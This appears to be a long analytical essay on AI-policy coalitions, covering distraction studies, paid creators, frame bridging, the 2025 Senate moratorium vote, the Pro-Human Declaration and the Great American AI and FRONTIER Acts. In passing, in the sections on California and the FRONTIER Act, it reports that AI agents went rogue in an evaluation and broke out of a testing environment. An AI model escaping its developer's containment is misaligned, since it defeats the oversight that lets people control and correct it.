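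The participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed their ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers would be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
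|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven numbers are positive. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they adjusted their results for the risk that some would look significant by chance. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 was significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051) and did not recur in Study 3. The headlines did make people more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on the five-point scale, but people still thought immediate harms from AI were more likely.

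The one negative result deserves some caution. Half the participants in Study 2 were British but none in Study 3 were, so Study 3 would not have reproduced a distraction effect confined to Britain. The experiments also tested a handful of headlines, while the critics worry about years of coverage.

A bigger limitation is that people can rate every harm highly, while governments and newspapers have to choose which ones to focus on. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction cannot also spend it on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer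 that money flowing to rival camps had polarised policymakers when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Researchers could test claims like hers by tracking how many hearings, grants and articles deal with each kind of harm, and checking whether present harms receive less attention when talk of extinction increases.

Sacks thinks Anthropic uses warnings about AI to spread fear and get more regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks the industry uses similar warnings to spread fear and get less. Both could be right about a company that wanted strict rules for future models and weak ones for its current products. The company's lobbying on current issues such as discrimination and deepfakes would show whether it wanted both.

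### Paid creators

Safety groups also pay online creators to talk about AI, which exposes the groups and the creators to the charge that they pass off a campaign as the creators' own concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science programme, got 1.8 million.

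Other groups fund creators less directly. The Future of Life Institute has supported 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required them to devote 60 percent of their content in that period to AI's effects on society. Fellows could draw their own conclusions, and a video about workplace automation counted as much as one about catastrophe.

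Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, defends the payments on the grounds that the public knows too little about AI and gets much of its information from creators. His defense doesn't address whether viewers know who paid. The charge of deception depends on how each video was labelled and whether viewers noticed the label. If a creator said at the start that ControlAI had paid for the video, viewers could use what they know about persuasion to judge it. Without that disclosure, they would probably take the creator's concern as independent.

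Green's case doesn't fit the charge well. He told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" but wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions. On his personal channel he had published unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of a book that predicts extinction. He was open about his doubts, though a viewer who saw only the sponsored episode might have assumed he shared ControlAI's fears.

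*A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that disclosure reduced people's opinion of the brand and its credibility. A group that discloses its payments should therefore expect its videos to persuade somewhat less. If it conceals the payments, it may persuade more people at first, but a reporter who finds the contract can discredit both the group and the creator.

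### The disclosure test

One way to tell a bait-and-switch from an ordinary alliance is to ask whether the supporter would still back the measure if she knew the advocate's main reason for wanting it. An advocate who expects that she wouldn't, and doesn't tell her the reason, is relying on her ignorance. The answer depends on the measure, as three examples show. In each, the advocate's main reason is the risk of extinction.

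Advocates of incident reporting can usually expect to avoid the charge of bait-and-switch. Suppose a nurse supports a law that makes AI companies report serious failures because she worries about faulty medical software, while the advocate mainly wants early warning that AI systems are escaping control. If the nurse learns this, she may find the advocate's worry far-fetched, but the law still gives her what she wanted. The Engagious focus groups support this guess, because participants backed policies that included compulsory incident reports whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But if the law counted only disasters as incidents, the nurse would get no reports about medical software and might feel that the advocate had used her.

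Rules on children's chatbots pass this test even more easily. A father who wants chatbots to stop discussing self-harm with teenagers would want that whatever the advocate's motives. But he might wonder why a group devoted to preventing extinction is working on rules that do little to prevent it. If the group hopes to build a mailing list for a later campaign to halt AI development, he could support the rules and still regret giving the group his name and money. The group should therefore ask for his support again when it starts that campaign.

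*A ban on superintelligence* is the most likely to fail. A graphic designer might support it because a campaigner told her that AI threatens her job. But software could take over much of her work without being more intelligent than humans in every domain, so the ban might not protect her. It would prevent only the extreme case in which AI can do every job. If she learned that the campaigner's main reason was the risk of extinction, and thought that was science fiction, she would have little reason left to support the ban. If she found that reason convincing, she might support the ban more strongly. The campaigner should tell her the main reason before asking for her signature.

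The same test applies to opponents of regulation. A Manhattan Democrat who turned against Alex Bores because of Think Big's ad about ICE might well have changed her mind if she had learned that the network behind the ad mainly objected to his AI law.

These answers are only predictions, but researchers could test them with a survey. They would give everyone a description of a proposed measure and an everyday reason for it, tell a random half that the advocate's main reason was the risk of extinction, and compare support between the two halves. If this disclosure lowered support from 70 to 65 percent, the survey would need about 1,400 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

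### Whether the charges reduce support

The marketing research suggests that these charges can damage a speaker's reputation, and in Robison's experiment even a false accusation of changing position lowered a politician's ratings. It is less clear whether the charges have reduced public support for AI rules. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings distract people, not whether accusations of bad faith turn them against regulation.

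Much of the public argument about this is assertion without evidence. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's hostility to AI, which he thought was increasing opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. In Kahn's account, neither offered data. They were also arguing about why people dislike AI, and someone can dislike AI, distrust Anthropic and want strict rules at once.

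Sacks's accusation was almost a year old when Coxon resigned, and it did not prevent a strong reaction. The Daily Wire cites a count of 2 governors, 7 senators and 13 representatives who responded to Coxon's post by calling for regulation. All but three were Democrats, and the three Republicans included Ted Cruz. The charge of regulatory capture may have kept other Republicans from joining them, but Democrats may just have been more willing to regulate from the start.

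An experiment could give a better answer. Researchers could show all participants Anthropic's case for incident reporting, show one group Sacks's accusation as well, and show another group both the accusation and Amodei's point about exempting small companies. They should ask about the company and the law separately, because people may judge the two differently. Even The Daily Wire's article, which treats Coxon's resignation as a stunt, says that his concerns deserve to be taken seriously and that leaving AI companies without any controls would be unwise.

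## Why a shared frame can unite groups that want different laws

An advocate who tells her allies her main reason for wanting a law can avoid the bait-and-switch charge, but she still has to agree with them on what the law should contain. Strain is most likely in a *frame-bridging coalition*, an alliance of groups that have different reasons for concern but share a frame they can all accept. They can often accept it because it doesn't specify what the government may do or who may sue.

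### How frames join groups and divide them

The sociologists David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford described *frame bridging* in a 1986 article on how movements recruit, *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*. Frame bridging means linking compatible frames that nobody has yet connected. A movement can do this without changing anyone's mind, by finding people who already share its complaint, for instance through another group's mailing list, and telling them that an organisation exists to act on it. In *frame extension*, a movement widens its frame to include concerns that matter to possible recruits but were incidental to its original aim.

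AI campaigners use both bridging and extension. A safety group is bridging when it tells conservatives who already distrust technology companies about a bill on AI testing. The Future of Life Institute came closer to extension when it put a concern about uncontrollable machines alongside family, faith and work under the slogan "Protect What's Human". Extension is riskier for a coalition because people who joined for the added concern may have no interest in the original one.

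Benford's later paper, *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), distinguishes disputes over what the problem is (*diagnostic*), over what to do about it (*prognostic*), and over how to present the cause so that it moves people (*frame resonance*). Peace activists could disagree about whether the weapons themselves or American foreign policy was to blame, whether to ask for a freeze or unilateral disarmament, and how much to frighten the public. Benford found that disputes damaged some groups but could also help, for example when factions divided the work between them.

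AI politics has all three kinds of disagreement. Hornberger and McNamee disagreed about whether AI poses an existential threat at all, Sanders and Bannon disagree about what to do, and campaigners disagree about whether to quote Elon Musk on the odds of annihilation. Tailored messages can ease a dispute over presentation, since each group can use its own words with its own audience, but they can't settle a dispute over what to do, because a law has the same text for every group.

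In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who favours limited government was surprised to agree with Sanders about lost jobs, privacy and the power of technology "oligarchs". But he suspected that they would "quickly diverge on the solutions". Sanders had written that Congress must act now, and the conservative asked, "Act how?" He admitted that he was in a similar bind, because he disliked new regulation but didn't trust the market to deal with AI either.

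### Agreement on a result and agreement on a principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of cooperation in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who hold incompatible theories of justice can often agree that a particular plaintiff should win, and they avoid conflict by not arguing about why. Sunstein also described the reverse, where people accept a general principle, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires in particular cases.

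Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed that researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who work on its long-term dangers cooperate on policies that serve both groups, while keeping their separate reasons. A plausible candidate is incident reporting, which the nurse and the advocate in the earlier example supported for different reasons.

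Their proposal works best when groups agree on a result. If two groups support the same clause, their different reasons hardly matter, at least until a court has to interpret it or someone proposes an amendment. Agreement on a principle leaves most decisions unmade. Two groups that both want "human control of AI" still have to decide which humans control it and what happens to a company that refuses.

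### Whether unlike partners succeed

Political scientists have found that diverse lobbying coalitions have some advantages. Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) found that congressional committees were more likely to take up a bill if the groups lobbying for it represented many different interests. The coalition's size and campaign donations mattered much less. Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019), a study of lobbying in five European countries, found that diverse coalitions did better mainly on issues that were attracting public attention. AI was one of those issues by the autumn of 2026.

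These studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, because groups of every kind may support a bill that already looks likely to succeed. Lorenz's result also concerns getting a committee's attention, which is far from passing a law.

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) argues that alliances of unlike groups can give advocates for the poor influence they couldn't buy. One example is the American welfare reform of 1996. Some Republicans wanted to require states to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Anti-abortion groups feared this would lead to more abortions, and feminist and anti-poverty groups feared it would hurt women and children. Congress dropped the requirement and left the choice to the states. The allies defeated it without having to agree on a welfare policy of their own.

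*Coalitions of Contention* (Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy, 2006) studies the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, where trade unionists marched with environmentalists. It distinguishes *event coalitions*, which form for one occasion, from *enduring coalitions*, whose members commit resources and agree on how to make decisions together. Groups that oppose a single provision need only an event coalition, but groups that want to write a law have to stay allied through months of drafting, so they need a way to decide who gives up what.

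Defenders of existing policy have a general advantage too. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that policy had not changed on most of them after four years.

### Eight possible bills

Partners can unite against one bill but be unable to agree on any other, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a federal AI bill can contain any combination of three provisions. Shutdown power (S) lets the government order a company to switch off a dangerous system. Liability (L) lets people harmed by AI sue its developer. Preemption (P) overrides state AI laws.

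Three groups have formed a coalition. A safety group requires S. A consumer group requires L and rejects P, because it trusts the states more than Congress. A security group requires S and P, because it wants one set of national rules for competing with China. The table shows which groups would accept each of the eight possible bills.

| Provisions in the bill | Safety group | Consumer group | Security group |
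|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| S | Yes | No | No |
| L | No | Yes | No |
| P | No | No | No |
| S and L | Yes | Yes | No |
| S and P | Yes | No | Yes |
| L and P | No | No | No |
| S, L and P | Yes | No | Yes |

All three groups reject a bill with P alone. The safety and security groups reject it because it lacks S, and the consumer group rejects it because it contains P and lacks L. They can campaign against it together under a slogan like "No free pass for AI" without misrepresenting their views. Yet no bill suits all three, whatever it includes of S and L, because the consumer group accepts only bills without P and the security group accepts only bills with it.

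All three groups reject three of the eight bills, and the number grows as the partners become more demanding. If the safety group also required L, all three would reject a fourth bill, the one with S alone. This is one reason such coalitions block bills more easily than they enact them. Each partner will vote no over a single objection, even one the others don't share, but they will all vote yes only if the same bill meets every partner's conditions.

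The safety group is in the most awkward position because it could get everything it requires at either partner's expense. It could pass S and L with the consumer group, or S and P with the security group. If it has promised the consumer group to defend state laws and the security group to deliver one national rule, the first draft of the bill will show that it can't keep both promises.

Real groups are more flexible than these. They may accept a bill they dislike if it improves on having no law. Failure also hurts some groups less than others. If Congress does nothing, states can go on writing liability laws, which suits the consumer group better than the others. A bill can also divide a provision. It might preempt state laws on testing the most powerful models but leave states free to protect children, and the consumer group might accept that. The side that wants preemption can use the same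 technique to break up a blocking coalition by offering each opponent an exemption for the laws it cares about most, as Ted Cruz tried to do in June 2025.

### The vote against the moratorium

Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws was close to a bill with P alone, because it didn't replace them with federal rules. *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) describes how the moratorium changed repeatedly and became less and less popular in the seven weeks after its introduction.

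The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement issued on behalf of Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among them, along with organisations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Inside Privacy adds legislators from all 50 states. The table gives some of their reasons, mostly from WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

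| Opponent | Reason |
|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell, Democratic senator from Washington | State laws protect consumers from robocalls and deepfakes |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator from Tennessee | States had protected children and performers while Congress failed to |
| Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | States have a right to regulate AI |
| AI safety advocates and local lawmakers | The industry wanted to avoid accountability for its products |

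Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to senators. Cantwell further objected that the text put $42 billion in broadband subsidies at risk, far more than the new $500 million fund. Catastrophic risk hardly came up in any of this, so the victory wasn't evidence that senators shared the safety groups' main concern.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had first proposed a moratorium the year before. He told Cheddar that the "differentiating factor" was many Republicans' hostility towards large technology companies. That hostility worked as a shared frame, letting a defender of states' rights and a consumer advocate both see the provision as a gift to those companies.

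On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn cared especially about two of these exemptions. Axios (2025) gave her main motives as Tennessee's own AI laws and her long campaign for a federal law on children's online safety. In the example's terms, Cruz was dividing P into parts and giving up those Blackburn could not accept.

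Under the amendment, even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Suppose a state required chatbot companies to check users' ages. That law would be on the list of exemptions, but a company could argue that the checks burdened its system unduly, and the state might have to win in court before it could enforce them. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt, and expected a lot of litigation.

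Groups on the left and right that agreed on little else now had almost the same complaint about a few words of the bill. More than 130 organisations objected to the condition, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Public Citizen called the text "a clever Trojan horse". Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end legal protection for children and content creators, according to the committee. A clearer exemption might have separated Blackburn from the others, but this one gave her reason to think she had conceded five years of preemption for very little.

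She withdrew on Monday. She said there were "problems with the language". StateScoop reports that she did not explain further when Politico asked why the deal had collapsed. She then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July.

The Senate was less united than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the moratorium, and the only vote against deletion came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill (Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*). Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for deletion, it needed only four Republican votes to pass.

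Accounts differ on how close the moratorium came to surviving. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that President Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone realised "the votes weren't there". Both may be right, since Beall was describing the hours after Blackburn left. If Cruz is right, the coalition nearly lost because one senator accepted an exemption, which suggests that blocking coalitions can be fragile too.

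The opponents' joint victory did not make it easier for them to pass laws together. Axios reported two days later that the fight had damaged relationships and was likely to complicate other technology bills, including the ones Blackburn wanted on children's online safety. Cruz chaired the committee that usually handles such bills.

The coalition re-formed when the idea of a federal ban returned that November. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found its members still giving different reasons. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, defended the rights of the states. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said that the AI industry controlled the White House. But opponents can also use a frame that nearly everyone accepts, and the other side had learned to borrow the popular reasons. In an advertisement, the nonprofit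 arm of Leading the Future argued that lawmakers should set AI standards that let American companies win, to protect children, jobs and intellectual property.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute spent 2026 trying to give this kind of alliance something to support. In January it brought together about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. According to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), church leaders and conservative academics sat with union representatives, and nobody had known beforehand who else was coming. The result, published in March, was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that Bannon, Glenn Beck and Ralph Nader endorsed.

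Other endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Staff from Heritage and the American Civil Liberties Union were listed as participants in New Orleans, but neither organisation is listed as an endorser. That may reflect objections to the text or only the caution of large organisations.

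The declaration covers two of the three provisions in the example and leaves out the one that divides the partners. Its "Off-Switch" principle requires that human operators be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly, and another principle makes developers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. It does not address whether federal law should displace state law, and it does not mention China.

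Even what the declaration does cover is open to different readings. A company's engineers are human operators, so a company with a working off switch could satisfy the off-switch principle without giving the government any power to use it. A separate principle calls for independent oversight with authority to "prohibit, and override", but does not specify who would have that authority. On liability, the Project Liberty Institute, one of the endorsers, attached a note saying that some provisions "will need elaboration" before they can become policy. In the draft that participants saw in New Orleans, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, a line that does not appear in the published text.

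On 15 September the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. Nearly 300 people came, including religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents of children who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke next and said American citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Curi (2026) observed in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be.

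Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China. Bannon wanted his embargo in place before Washington turned to domestic rules, and he also wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders wanted a treaty, which would probably require some way for each country to check what the other was building. That would be difficult to arrange if the two countries were so completely separated.

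They differed on superintelligence too, though less visibly. Sanders announced a bill to ban it permanently, while the declaration Bannon signed would prohibit it only until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. Bannon also told the audience, "We're not doomers." He called for a national regulator without saying whether federal authority would replace the states' rules or add to them, the issue on which Cruz had been defeated.

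The assembly could still help, because vague principles can bring together people who would have refused to sign a detailed bill, and partners who have met may find it easier to bargain later. Nobody could honestly sign the declaration and then support leaving AI companies to police themselves. But it gave legislators little guidance on what to concede. Brad Carson of Public First told Hindustan Times that a bipartisan law might require compromise on how easily the government can shut down an errant model, and on whether to cover liability and children's chatbots as well as existential risks. Those are choices about S and L, the provisions the endorsers supposedly agreed on. Two weeks after the assembly, bipartisan talks on a safety bill had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

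### Support for "regulation" and for particular measures

Polls seem to show that the public already agrees on regulating AI, even though politicians don't. Hindustan Times reports that about eight in ten Americans support regulating AI even if it slows innovation. Support mostly held up in the best-known poll of the declaration's principles, which asked about particular measures rather than "regulation" in general.

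*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a Future of Life Institute survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted in February 2026. Given two general visions of AI, 80 percent chose the one with human control and accountable companies, including 89 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 percent of Donald Trump's. Eighty-three percent agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems, 77 percent wanted independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, and 73 percent wanted developers to be legally liable. A smaller majority, 69 percent, supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, but only 9 percent disagreed, and about a fifth had no firm view.

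These figures come from a group that campaigns for the principles, and its wording helped produce them. The general vision that respondents favoured included strong privacy rights and protection for children, while the alternative offered fast progress and few rules. More importantly, the measures were hardly more specific than the vision. Respondents considered whether a system should have an off switch, but not whether a federal agency should be able to use it against the company's wishes. The published results also don't cover preemption, the central issue in the moratorium fight.

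Asking about each measure separately also can't show how many people would support a whole bill. If 83 percent of voters favour an off switch and 73 percent favour liability, at least 56 percent must favour both, which is still a majority. But if a hypothetical 60 percent also favoured one national law in place of state laws, as few as 16 percent might want all three. The true overlap would probably be larger, but only a question about complete bills could measure it.

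Congress faced a version of this problem in September 2026 with a bill on a much narrower subject, data centres' effect on electricity bills. Almost everyone agreed that households should not pay for the industry's power lines, and the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. But the bill only required state regulators to consider making the companies pay. In the Senate, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected, "They want it optional, which means zero. We want it mandatory," according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. All but four Democrats voted against advancing the bill, which got 57 of the 60 votes it needed.

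## What happened when AI bills were drafted

Partners may split over a bill because a shared frame concealed their disagreement until someone wrote the text. They may also have known about the disagreement all along and hoped to bargain, or lobbyists and party leaders may have created it later by changing what one partner wanted or could politically support. The frame caused the split only in the first case. The dates of public statements often help to identify the cause, because a partner who objected publicly before the text appeared can't have been misled by the frame.

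### California and New York

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue careless developers. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill, and its supporters later included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

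That August, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency from the bill, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anthropic, which had requested changes like these, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other companies stayed opposed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Opponents had attacked the text in public for months, so no framing of the bill had hidden these disagreements.

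Wiener asked for much less in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for catastrophic harm. In terms of the earlier example, Wiener got a law by giving up both S and L. A gap in the law became obvious in 2026 when, according to Hindustan Times, the law did not apply to the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI's agents went rogue during an evaluation designed to provoke bad behaviour.

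In New York, Alex Bores's RAISE Act requires faster incident reports than California's SB 53 and carries larger fines, even in the weaker form that Governor Kathy Hochul signed. Hindustan Times attributes the weakening of both laws to opponents such as the super PAC network Leading the Future. This is more plausible for New York than for California, because the network was only weeks old when Newsom signed SB 53. Lobbying explains the split between Hochul and Bores better than framing does, because they were arguing over a text that legislators had already passed.

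### The Great American AI Act

Members of Congress mainly disagreed over what the states should give up in exchange for federal rules. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them.

The main safety duties applied to companies that developed the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office, these companies would have to publish a framework explaining how they assessed and managed catastrophic risk. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They would also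 have to hire a licensed private auditor, which the draft calls an *independent verification organization*, to check that they followed their framework and that it was good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and employees who reported them would be protected from retaliation.

The draft gave officials no emergency power to stop a dangerous model, although state and federal attorneys general could ask a court to make a company obey the rules.

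In exchange, the states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use or deploy AI, and their general laws and common-law remedies would survive. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected California to lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking. The office described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a gentler word than "preempted", but Roll Call found that the draft made no distinction between the two. The office can't have hidden much by using the gentler word, because it wrote in its own summary that the clause "preempts" state law.

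The draft also offered something to nearly every audience that AI campaigners court. Employers would have to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor. Conservatives would get a study of whether the government pressures AI companies to limit speech, and China hawks would get a ban on China joining American-led alliances on AI standards unless US trade officials certified that it complied with world trade rules. These provisions did not save the draft. A benefit for one partner doesn't help if the bill also contains something that partner won't accept. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed the draft over preemption despite the layoff notices.

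### Who objected to the draft

Earlier that week, before reading the draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had started running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". The draft proposed a three-year limit on state laws about model development, but a viewer might have thought it would stop states from regulating AI at all. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard set by state laws into a federal maximum. But he has also accepted that a comprehensive federal law could preempt state ones, so he was rejecting this draft's terms rather than all preemption.

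The most revealing response came from the Alliance for Secure AI, which was founded out of concern about catastrophic risk but turned down a bill on the subject. Brendan Steinhauser praised the draft for being bipartisan and addressing loss of control. But he argued that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had done far more for child safety and consumers.

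Most laws on those subjects would have survived under the sponsors' reading, since they govern how companies offer AI to the public, not how they build it. But if a state required chatbot companies to train their models not to encourage self-harm, a company could argue that the state was regulating development. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The exemptions in the 2025 moratorium deal had raised the same worry.

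Steinhauser may also have been staying loyal to allies. The Alliance had publicly defended states' freedom to legislate in June 2025, so its partners could have predicted its answer a year later. The split with Trahan was therefore known from the start. If anything, the earlier campaign had been so explicit about state laws that it made it hard for the Alliance to accept a trade.

One signatory of the letter, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had already lost a bill after his own party's White House opposed it. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Utah House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. In this case party leadership is the most likely cause of the split, although the senators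 could have had doubts of their own. Despite opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

House Democrats split on the day the draft appeared. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer wrote, in a statement by the party's commission on AI, which they led, that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and couldn't even be a basis for discussion. Lieu later added that the commission spoke only for itself and would have its own framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control next year".

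His remark suggests that timing mattered. A party that expects to win the House in five months can get better terms by waiting. Lobbying may have contributed too, since Public First had spent money to help Foushee and had urged Gottheimer's constituents to press him to defend state laws. Members may also have thought the draft was too weak, as they said. Framing is the least likely explanation, because Trahan had faced criticism over preemption before anyone saw the text.

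Republican leaders were no more helpful. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but expected the bill to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee, not from Obernolte. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) also lists industry groups among the opponents, so preemption had not satisfied all the companies that stood to gain from it.

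### The FRONTIER Act

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors divided it and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The parts on research and education went through the Science Committee separately. Dividing the draft made each part easier to handle, but unions no longer had anything to gain for their members by supporting the safety bill. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December.

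The FRONTIER Act added the power that the June draft had lacked. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after making a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and appeal to the federal courts. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to prosecution.

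Critics of the June draft may have done more to bring about this change than the Hugging Face hack did. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, mentioned in her statement on the bill that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". But the section on emergency orders runs to more than ten pages of detailed procedure, so the sponsors had probably decided to include the power before they heard about the hack.

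The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the same text. Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" for developers and continued American leadership, according to his office's announcement. Trahan said that Americans deserved confidence in how companies developed the most powerful models. Houchin wanted incidents like the hack to become public and thought guardrails would help the country stay ahead of its adversaries (Lori Trahan's office). These reasons are compatible, and no sponsor had to accept another's, so tailoring them did no harm once the partners had settled the text.

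The preemption clause was narrower than the one in June. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and it would explicitly preserve laws that protect minors. Trahan's office said the aim was to match preemption to what the Act regulated, which is close to what Steinhauser had asked for. But the clause still covered the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, and of Fiefia's failed bill. The summary also includes no time limit. If the clause had none, it would restrict states for longer than the June clause, though in fewer areas.

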